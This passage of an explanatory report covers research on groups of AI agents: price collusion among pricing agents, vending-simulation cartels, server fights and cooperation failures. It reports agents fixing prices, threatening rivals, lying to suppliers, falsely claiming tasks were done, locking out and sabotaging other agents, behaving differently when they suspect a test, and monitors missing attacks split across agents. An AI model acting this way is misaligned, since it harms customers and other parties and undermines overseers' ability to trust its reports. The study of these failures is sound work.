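Lee tested this with four sellers run by the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set to reason as little as possible. The agents could not communicate, but each saw the last 20 rounds. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, in a prompt that did not mention coordination or undercutting. Lee ran 20 games of 200 rounds for each of eleven combinations of models.

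In this market the unit cost is 1, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller earns 0.20 a round at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive price. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08. By the same reasoning as before, the threat of permanent competition would deter that cut if δ were at least (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54.

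The table gives Lee's averages for the last 50 rounds. Where it lists two models, each ran two of the four sellers.

| Models | Profit index | Average price | Games in which prices settled, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
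| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The index is lowest for the GPT market, but its sellers were not competing. Their average price was above what a monopolist would charge, which drove customers away. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. In four of the 20 Gemini games, all four sellers similarly stayed at 3.00, the price they happened to open with, and earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Some of the high prices in such experiments are therefore mistakes that hurt both sellers and customers.

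Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. The index averaged 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini and Claude earned more when they shared a market than either did in a single-model market. Only the market with one seller per model was clearly less collusive than the single-model average, and half of its games ended near the competitive price. With 20 games per combination, the evidence for most of the other differences is weak.

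Other experiments had similar results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026, summarised by Lee) paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a market where two sellers choose quantities instead of prices. The mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs that shared a model. Using different software at a town's two petrol stations therefore does little to protect customers from collusion. Customers may be better protected in a market with four suppliers of pricing agents, but the evidence for this is one experiment with cheap models.

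Lee also found that the sellers who raised prices did not gain the most. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices in the early rounds but had almost stopped by round 30. Gemini's prices started and ended highest, so the markets it shared with Claude or DeepSeek settled at higher prices. In the market Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers averaged 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. DeepSeek's slightly lower price attracted enough customers to put it 0.28 ahead on the profit index. In the paired markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT.

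This fits an older theory of price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and the others profit by charging slightly less. It would complicate a lawsuit, because a court would identify different sellers depending on whether it looked for the one that led prices up or the one that profited most. The leader gained the least of the three collusive models, and the largest profits went to a seller that had only followed.

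### High prices without threats

In the worked example, only the fear of punishment keeps the price at 20, but Lee's sellers rarely punished undercutting. When a competitor undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. High prices lasted largely because these sellers had stopped adjusting their prices, even when competitors were taking their customers.

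Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a system of reward and punishment. By that definition, Fish and colleagues' agents come closer to colluding than Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers do, though customers pay high prices in both cases.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that regulators could not solve the problem just by banning pricing software that makes threats, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reported in October 2025. The proof relies on the idea of regret. A seller has regret if it would have earned more by always charging some other price. It has swap regret if it would have earned more by replacing one price with another wherever it used the first, for example by charging 18 every time it charged 20. Some learning algorithms guarantee that average swap regret approaches zero over many rounds. In 2024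 the computer scientist Jason Hartline and two students showed that prices become competitive if both sellers in a market use such algorithms.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied the case where only the first seller does. The second picks its price at random, with fixed probabilities, regardless of what the first charges, so it cannot make threats.

Here is an idealised case. A product costs nothing to make, and in each round one buyer takes the cheaper of two offers, up to £100. The second seller charges exactly £100 in 37% of rounds and otherwise picks a price between £37 and £100. It chooses the odds so that, for any price p in this range, its own price is higher than p with probability 37/p. The first seller can now calculate what each of its own prices would earn:

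- at £50 it is cheaper 74% of the time and earns £37 a round on average;
- at £74 it is cheaper half the time and again earns £37;
- just below £100 it is cheaper 37% of the time and still earns about £37.

The first seller gains nothing by cutting its price, so it may as well charge almost £100, and a slight change in the odds would make that its best choice. It then wins 37% of rounds, while the second seller wins the other 63% at various lower prices, and each earns about £37 a round. The buyer pays about £74 on average, although competition would have brought the price down to almost nothing.

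The 37% is 1/e rounded, where e is about 2.718, and the two sellers' shares add up to 2/e, or about 74%. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved only that prices reach some smaller fraction of the monopoly price, but in their numerical results prices reached at least 74% of it.

With the right odds, neither seller can do better by switching to another algorithm, so the high price is a Nash equilibrium. The odds do not have to be exact, because high prices arise with any policy for the second seller that earns it at least as much as picking prices at random.

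Hartline doesn't regard this as collusion, because collusion requires at least two parties and a single seller must be able to avoid it by its own actions. He proposes banning all pricing algorithms except those that guarantee no swap regret. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the proof, points out that a seller with regret may just be "kind of dumb", which has never been illegal. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that algorithms that guarantee only no ordinary regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices, so that weaker guarantee would not be enough for Hartline's purpose.

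The proof covers two sellers and assumes one uses an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee, which a language model with a prompt does not have, so it doesn't predict what LLM agents will charge. But it does mean a regulator could search an agent's notes and pricing rules, find no threats, and still not know whether the market was competitive.

### Cartels among vending machines

Agents that can write to each other may agree to fix prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. The single-player version has no competitors, so it cannot show whether an agent would join a cartel.

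Earlier in 2026, Andon Labs found several Claude models forming cartels, lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Later tests only partly support Anderson's report that this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left some training out of Opus 4.8. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the new model no longer engaged in the other misconduct but still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it accepted a competitor's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened competitors with a price war if they did not keep to the agreed prices.

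Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it paid honest ones roughly twice as much. This would make sense if the missing training had taught useful suspicion along with ruthlessness. But Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, so the missing training probably does not explain the whole decline.

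The improvement did not last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026), Claude Fable 5 played five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share that dealt with coordination was more than twice as high. In one game, Fable 5 rejected price fixing in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting it as market stabilisation.

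Over the summer, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. In one test it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, models from two other developers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the three emailed one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, but nothing enforced the agreement, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to take customers from both competitors, as in the three-seller example.

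Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in September that the next Claude model, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The other two models in its four games did not collude either. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, for instance by sending one of them invented competitor prices. Andon Labs did not say what had changed in the model's training. Anthropic has said in general terms that it is renewing its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

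These tests suggest that developers can change whether a model joins cartels, but that the next version may not behave like the last. Each test involves only a few games, and the models often recognise that they are in a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. A model might therefore behave better in a real shop than in the test, or worse if it avoided collusion only because it expected the test to penalise it, as Opus 4.8 sometimes did.

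"Behaves well alone" also describes some of these agents better than others. Lee's sellers only chose a price and wrote a short note about it. Several of the vending agents lied to suppliers even when they ran their machine without competitors, so a single-model test could have revealed a risk of misconduct, though not of cartels in particular.

### Is the instruction to blame?

Fish and colleagues, Lee, and Anthropic all made profit their sellers' only goal. In the vending simulation, the prompt for the tests of Claude Mythos Preview also included a threat to shut down agents that made too little money, according to an online profile of Andon Labs. Sceptics can fairly say that the experimenters supplied the motive, and Fish and colleagues' two prompts show that even a small change in wording can affect prices.

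But a desire for profit does not by itself lead to high prices, because it also makes sellers undercut their competitors. In a market that opens only once, it would drive the price down to cost. In Lee's experiment, the same prompt in the same market produced an index of 0.79 with Claude and 0.24 with DeepSeek, so differences between the models must help explain why Claude held its price and DeepSeek cut its price.

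Telling agents not to collude may not help either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a ban to the prompt, and Lee reports that it did not reduce collusion.

The objection is stronger as a warning about how realistic the experiments are. A shop might also tell its agent to clear old stock or stay within 5% of the cheapest competitor, and such instructions could lower prices even if the agent were inclined to collude. Other instructions could raise prices. For example, if two shops both tell their agents to match the cheapest competitor, each agent will immediately match the other's discounts, which could discourage discounting even if neither manager intended it. Researchers could test this by collecting the prompts that real firms use and running agents with those prompts against one another in the same markets.

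### What evidence from real markets would show

Field studies of older pricing software give reason for concern. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found, in Lee's summary, that margins in markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. If the software had only predicted demand better, a station should have been able to profit from it without its rival adopting it too. Fish and colleagues cite another study in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing.

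Amazon faces a related accusation in a lawsuit described in Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026). The suit alleges that the company's algorithm immediately matched competitors' price changes to the penny and never undercut them. If so, competitors would have had little to gain from a discount, as in the example of the matched price cut. The algorithm is not an LLM agent.

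Some airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, so evidence on language models in real markets may become available. To learn from it, researchers would need to know which model each seller uses and when the seller adopted it, and they would need frequent records of prices, sales and costs. The sales and cost records could let them estimate the profit index and check whether a price rise only reflects more expensive fuel or stronger demand.

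The first step is to compare sellers with and without local competitors, as was done for the petrol stations. If margins rise only after the last competitor in a market lets an agent set its prices, and do not rise for sellers without local competitors, weaker competition is the likely cause. If margins rise just as much for sellers without competitors, the agents are probably better at judging what customers will pay.

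Even this comparison could mislead, because firms choose when to adopt an agent and may do so when they already expect higher profits. A large online marketplace could avoid this problem with an experiment that lets sellers use LLM agents in randomly chosen product categories and restricts the others to simple pricing rules for a few months. A lasting price difference, with similar costs in both groups, would be much stronger evidence than any simulation. If the marketplace also introduced occasional small discounts of its own, researchers could see whether agents punish a price cut, match it or ignore it.

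Regulators could also use data to test sellers for swap regret, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). Hartline and colleagues devised a method that does not require access to an algorithm's code. Regulators would have to test every seller in the market, since a seller that passes can still charge high prices alongside one that fails.

In a theoretical model by Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), AI agents collude to keep prices high, but even one person who takes over a firm's pricing and follows a no-regret strategy can break the collusion and bring prices down. If this holds in practice, another thing to look for is a fall in prices when a firm takes pricing back from its agent. A manager who only approves the agent's proposals would not have the same effect, because the manager has little reason to refuse a high price that earns the firm a good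 profit.

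## Conflict, congestion and conformity among agents

Agents that fix prices harm customers by cooperating with each other. Groups of agents can also fail by fighting over a shared system or using it up. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which is a problem when a task requires them to choose differently.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages tested what agents do when their instructions are incompatible. Three copies of one Claude model each had their own computer and access to a fourth, which ran the program they had been told to rewrite. None knew about the others at the start. Each group ran for four hours, and the researchers repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

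Whenever an agent deployed its own version, it replaced another agent's, so agents kept finding their finished work undone. Every model tested soon treated this as deliberate obstruction, although the other agents were only following their own instructions. The agents defended their work and damaged their rivals', which gave the rivals more reason to believe the obstruction was deliberate. As the conflict escalated, they shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the server and disguised their own software.

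Anthropic classed a run as ending by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way out. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or did not settle. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, left apologies in the shared files, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden program it had left running.

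The 98% offers limited reassurance because it covers only how runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before reversing its actions and agreeing to a truce. On a real business's server, the lockout might have done its damage by then. And a company whose agents clashed like this a thousand times a year would still have about 20 conflicts that ended without a truce.

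Each instruction was reasonable by itself, but no compromise could satisfy all three. An agent that does whatever it takes to finish its task looks excellent in a single-model test but is the worst kind to have in this experiment.

### A queue that everyone floods

Agents can also get in one another's way without being hostile. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place many times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

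This is a commons problem, because whoever uses more of a shared resource gets the whole benefit while everyone shares the harm. Suppose ten agents each send 100 requests an hour and the system picks the winners at random, so each agent gets 10% of the places. If one agent doubles its requests, it sends 200 out of 1,100 and gets about 18%, while the others drop to about 9%. The others now have the same reason to double theirs. Once they all have, each agent is back at 10% and the system has twice as many requests to handle. Nothing stops the agents from doubling again, and if handling requests uses capacity that could have run jobs, everyone ends up with less than at the start.

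Reid and colleagues give more ordinary examples, such as a team of agents that shares a fixed daily allowance for a paid online service, or energy-trading agents that draw on the same reservoir. They point out that an agent told to conserve the resource soon loses out to agents that don't.

Engineers have long dealt with excessive requests by limiting how many each user may send. A well-run system would probably have had such a limit, so the 2.4 million requests show what agents may do without one.

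### Fishing from one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies the commons problem in more detail using GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

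Five agents fishing a lake that holds 100 tons of fish can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave double to 100 by the next month. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10, only 40 tons are left, and they grow back to 80. To restore the lake to 100, the group must then catch 20 tons less than usual the next month, or 4 tons less each. Over the two months, the agent that took extra gains 6 tons, and each of the others loses 4.

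Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two similar problems, a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for the full twelve months in 53% of runs, while smaller models usually exhausted it in the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Groups also lasted longer when the prompt asked each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. The researchers concluded that most models failed because they did not work out the long-term effects of their catches. When a greedy newcomer joined a group that had learned restraint, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33%.

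If poor foresight was the main problem, newer models should do better, and most of them do when the lake can supply more fish than the agents need. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 on a version where each agent also needs 7 tons a month to survive. The lake could supply 50 tons a month, and the five agents needed 35 in total. The fishery lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs, but results differed greatly between models. GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents alive in every run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and its fishery collapsed after fewer than three rounds on average.

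Rehm then let the lake's capacity shrink, so that it could feed all five agents only if they saved their early surplus. All five survived in 2 of 40 runs. Letting the agents write and vote on binding rules did not improve this result. On the easy lake, rule-making raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

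Unequal power can also lead agents to exhaust a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents draw on a pool of money that replenishes itself. Groups of GPT-5 agents with equal rights preserved the pool in all five runs. When one agent could wait for the others to choose and then take everything that was left, GPT-5 groups lost the pool in all five runs, after about four rounds on average, while groups of GPT-4o, an older model, preserved it every time. GPT-5 groups also preserved the pool every time when the last agent to choose had the same limit as the rest, so the lack of a limit caused their losses.

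### Paying into a common fund

A common fund reverses the lake's dilemma, because agents must give something up to create the shared benefit. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each in every round of a simulation called SanctSim. Tokens that agents paid into a fund grew by 60%, and its members split the total equally. If all seven share one fund, a member gets back 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, tokens for each one it pays in. Each agent therefore does better by keeping its tokens, but each would have 32 if everyone paid in everything and only 20 if nobody paid in anything. In each round, the agents chose between a fund whose members could reward or punish one another at their own expense and a fund without such sanctions.

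Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with a similar design. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Each reasoning model in the study contributed less on average than any of the four conventional models. Contributing nothing is the game's Nash equilibrium, so the reasoning models may have been better at working out the selfish strategy and then followed it.

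*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, tested whether moral reasons would outweigh payoffs. In its simulation, MoralSim, nine models played prisoner's dilemmas and common-fund games in which the selfish move also meant doing something wrong, such as breaking a contract or misusing customers' private data. Every model cooperated more often than in a neutral version of the games. But the rate of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and no model was consistent across situations. Most of these agents faced an opponent scripted to always cooperate or always defect, so the results are better evidence of each model's tendencies than of how groups behave.

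Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to current agents. But the studies show that two models of similar age can behave very differently in the same dilemma.

### Copies that choose alike

Two agents that run on the same model differ only in their surrounding software and in their context, meaning their instructions and whatever they have read and done. If those are the same too, the agents often make the same choice even when they have countless options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their own working copy of the code the same name. In a writing workshop that left the subject open, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

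This does more harm when the agents' payoffs depend on one another. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. With the payoffs from the two-bank example, each agent's payoff would drop from 3 a round to 1. Being alike could have helped them, because two players who always make the same choice get either 3 each or 1 each, so they should prefer to cooperate. Their similarity therefore explains why all of them defected rather than just some, but not why they chose to defect.

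*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured how much a group loses when its members all make the same choice. Nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. All nine agents had just learned that A was working again after a failure. They could have completed eight jobs by splitting up between the servers. If all nine chose A, it would complete six jobs and turn three away, while B sat idle.

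The researchers ran 24 groups for each of five models. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol together sent 647 of 648 requests to server A. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer four times and otherwise always chose A. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake and sent most of its requests to the smaller server.

Selfishness can't explain this result, because an agent that chose A along with the other eight had a 67% chance of success but would have been certain to succeed at B. The agents did not know how many others were left, but Haiku still chose A every time when Ezaki and colleagues told it the number. The agents were not following one another either, because none could see the others' choices. Agents that receive the same text have the same probability of choosing each server, and for these models the probability of choosing A was close to 100%. If each agent had independently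 chosen A with a probability of 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When the nine agents in a group had different numbers, Sol's average rose from 6 completed jobs to 7.25. When all nine had the same number, the average fell to 5.12. Gemini also did better with different numbers, but Haiku's and Luna's results barely changed. Crowding did no harm when A had room for everyone or when the agents had another round to try again.

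Chance alone is a poor way to spread agents out. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, give an upper limit for N agents that choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities. The chance that they all pick different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If agents choose targets independently and uniformly at random, the probability that they all pick different ones is one half for two agents and two targets, and about 1 in 2,750 for ten agents and ten targets. Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice does not reliably solve this. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, agents predicted correctly more than 90% of the time when they had to pick the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to pick different ones. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" made little difference unless they were also prompted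 to use these roles to divide the work.

Using different models may not reduce congestion. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that when a resource was scarce, mixing models made the overload worse. Experience with human crowds may not help predict what agents will do, either. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents and people reacted in opposite ways to the same warning.

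### Why ten copies are not ten judgements

The tendency to choose alike also weakens a common argument for using many agents, that they can check one another. Suppose ten agents review a change to a program, safe and harmful changes are equally common, and each agent is right four times out of five. If one agent calls the change safe, the odds that it is safe are 4 to 1.

If the ten agents make their mistakes independently, each verdict of "safe" multiplies the odds by 4, so ten of them bring the odds to 4¹⁰ to 1, or more than a million to one. But if the agents are copies that read the same text and always return the same verdict, the other nine verdicts add no information. The odds remain 4 to 1, and all ten agents approve one in five harmful changes.

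Real copies vary somewhat, because a language model picks its words partly at random. A standard formula from statistics shows how far this helps. If n equally accurate agents each estimate some quantity, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), then averaging their estimates is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 2. Averaging removes the random part of their errors and leaves the part they share. Anderson therefore recommends that the model that monitors agents should always be a different one, ideally from a different family.

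Agents can also become alike by copying one another. Giordano De Marzo and colleagues gave every agent in a group one of two meaningless options, then repeatedly showed one agent at a time what all the others had and asked it to choose again. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that agents running on most of the ten models tended to switch to the more popular option, although nothing in their prompts told them to. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30 and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so with 1,000, the largest number tested. Neither option was better, so the experiment does not show whether agents would follow a majority that was plainly wrong.

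### Facts that only one agent holds

Psychologists use a test called the hidden profile to study groups in which the majority starts out wrong. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two good things about Ann. There are four good things about Beth, but each agent knows only one, and it is a different one for each agent. Every agent therefore starts with two points for Ann and one for Beth. They will see that Beth leads by four to two only if they pool what they know.

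Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, in which four agents compared two options and then voted. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because the facts all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains that this comparison separates failures of discussion from failures of individual reasoning. The groups failed to pool evidence that their agents could weigh individually.

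Human groups have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of many experiments in which groups spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member had. In Anthropic's account, members either never mention what only they know or don't press it once a consensus has formed.

Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more would create another problem, because the dissenter may be lying. In a separate test of this problem, Anthropic had an agent choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often the scout lied, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

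### What newer models do better

On several of these tests, newer models coordinate better. Mythos 5 usually reached a truce and usually found the hidden facts. Newer models have also improved at shared programming. In Anthropic's computer-game experiment, groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but got few into the final program, often because the changes clashed. Newer models completed most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by working in separate files, and only Sonnet 5 agents really shared code while completing most of their changes.

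More capable models are not always more cooperative, even when cooperating has no downside. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and the instructions told each of them to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of what perfect cooperation would have achieved, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

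To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 agents reached 95% of the maximum, so they knew how to ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer, they reached 15% because they withheld information they would have lost nothing by sharing. A small payment for sharing improved the results of models with this problem. General ability barely correlated with group performance across the eight models tested, though eight are too few to rule out a modest link.

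Greater capability seems to help most when agents fail because they misunderstand their situation, such as by mistaking a conflicting instruction for an attack or not foreseeing that the lake will run out. It helps less when an agent understands the situation and still acts against the group, as GPT-5 did when it could empty the pool. It can also make a conflict worse at first. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often succeeded in locking out the other agents before making peace, and warned that models that are better at carrying out actions can take forceful ones sooner.

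### Outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, trouble was more likely than in ordinary use because the agents started at the same moment and had nobody to ask. Some could also lock out a colleague, which they would not have the power to do in a company.

The study *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) came closer to ordinary use. Its six agents had email accounts, lasting memory, a chat service and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers gave them ordinary requests and also tried to break them.

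The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed private information and used up computing resources in endless loops. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several told their owners they had finished tasks when they had not. In some cases, agents picked up unsafe practices from one another and spread defamatory claims about a person or agent.

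These cases show that such failures can happen with real tools, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and a single success was enough for a case. Some of their attacks failed, including one in which the agents coordinated with each other over a suspicious request. People also started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used the features for working unprompted, which often malfunctioned, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. The study is therefore better evidence about agents that many people can reach than about agents left to deal with one another.

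Agents have also coordinated outside planned studies of group behaviour. In mid-2026, agents that were supposed to work separately did so through unplanned channels. Anderson worries that if something in a shared environment, such as a widely used website or a company's main code repository, leads one agent to misbehave, it may do the same to every agent that encounters it. A fault that would be a nuisance in one agent could then appear in thousands at once.

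Companies that run many agents could use their own records to find out how common such failures are. They would need to count how often two agents undo each other's work, requests pile up on a shared service, and agents make the same mistake on the same day. To calculate a rate, they would also need to count the occasions when agents shared a system and nothing went wrong.

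## Can a reviewer see a harm that no single action contains?

A person who approves an agent's actions usually sees one proposed action and the agent's reason for it. When agents together overload a queue or keep a price high, each action can look acceptable on its own. The reviewer can prevent the harm only if something on the screen reveals it.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Engineers say that a property "composes" if a group has it whenever every member does. For example, if none of a firm's agents holds the password to the payroll database, the group does not hold it either. A spending limit does not compose, because ten agents that may each spend £1,000 can spend £10,000 between them.

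Anderson argues that many safety properties can fail in a whole system even when they hold for each part. One example is the spying campaign that hackers split into harmless-looking subtasks. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors miss attacks of this kind when they read each agent's record separately. Similarly, Bisconti and colleagues point out that agents can each follow their access rules while their combined answers reveal protected information. For example, one hospital agent might tell a caller which ward a patient is in, and another might say which illness that ward treats.

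An equilibrium is a property of a combination of strategies, so nobody can tell whether one agent's strategy is part of a harmful equilibrium without knowing what the other agents do. Testing a single model or reviewing a single action leaves out the other agents.

### Three approvals and a cartel

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work for three competing shops, and each approves the prices that their own shop's agent proposes. As in the earlier three-seller example, the product costs each shop 10, and 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest shop if it charges 20 or less. All three shops charge 18, so each sells 30 units a day and makes a profit of 240.

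Ana's agent proposes to keep the price at 18 tomorrow. It explains that the other two shops charge 18, and that when it last cut the price to 17, both matched it within the hour and Ana's shop earned only 210 that day. It adds that raising the price to 19 would lose every customer. All of this is true, and 18 is the best reply to how the other shops behave, so Ana approves. Ben and Chloe approve similar proposals for the same reasons.

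Competition would have brought the price down to about 10, so customers pay roughly 720 a day too much. That figure does not appear on anyone's screen. Ana knows that her own shop makes 8 on each unit, but her shop may buy cheaply while the others barely break even. The matched price cut doesn't rule this out, because shops sometimes sell at a loss for a few days to keep their customers. Someone with all three shops' costs and a full price history could see that every shop makes 8 a unit and that no price cut has lasted. But competitors don't normally show one another their costs, and doing so might help them run a cartel.

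Testing Ana's agent beforehand might not have helped. Suppose its rule is to charge whatever earns the most, given how competitors respond. In a test against two scripted shops that always charge 18, it would charge 17.99, take all 90 customers and earn about 719. The tester would conclude that it competes hard. In the real market it follows the same rule, but competitors match its cuts.

### Failures inside one firm

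A firm that owns all the agents and can read all their records should spot such problems more easily. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) studied this case with five simulated workplaces and ten models from seven companies.

In one workplace, five agents with jobs such as support, billing and customer retention dealt in turn with the same customer. Each could grant credit up to its own limit, and the firm allowed $40 in total per customer each quarter. Three $15 credits, for example, could each be within an agent's limit but total $45. The agents exceeded the firm's cap in 47 of 60 runs. They could look up earlier credits but did so less often when the researchers put them under more pressure to perform. A person approving the third credit would have needed the same history to notice the problem.

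Another workplace tested how information changes as agents pass it on. A finance manager said in a meeting that they personally favoured an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. In one run, an agent's summary didn't mention that the discount still lacked approval, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved. Someone checking that email against the database would have found nothing wrong. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the committee had approved the discount or whether the request had even gone to the committee.

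Agents also gave away confidential information when one agent passed a question to another. A specialist agent could check what the person asking was allowed to see, but it did not check that person's permissions in any of the 90 runs. In 70 of them, restricted information reached someone without the right to see it.

No model was the safest in all five workplaces, so a firm could not avoid these failures just by choosing the right model. But Ma and colleagues designed the workplaces to make the failures possible, so the rates do not measure how often they happen in real firms. No human reviewers took part, so the experiments show what reviewers would have had to notice, but not how many would have noticed it.

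### Tracing the cause afterwards

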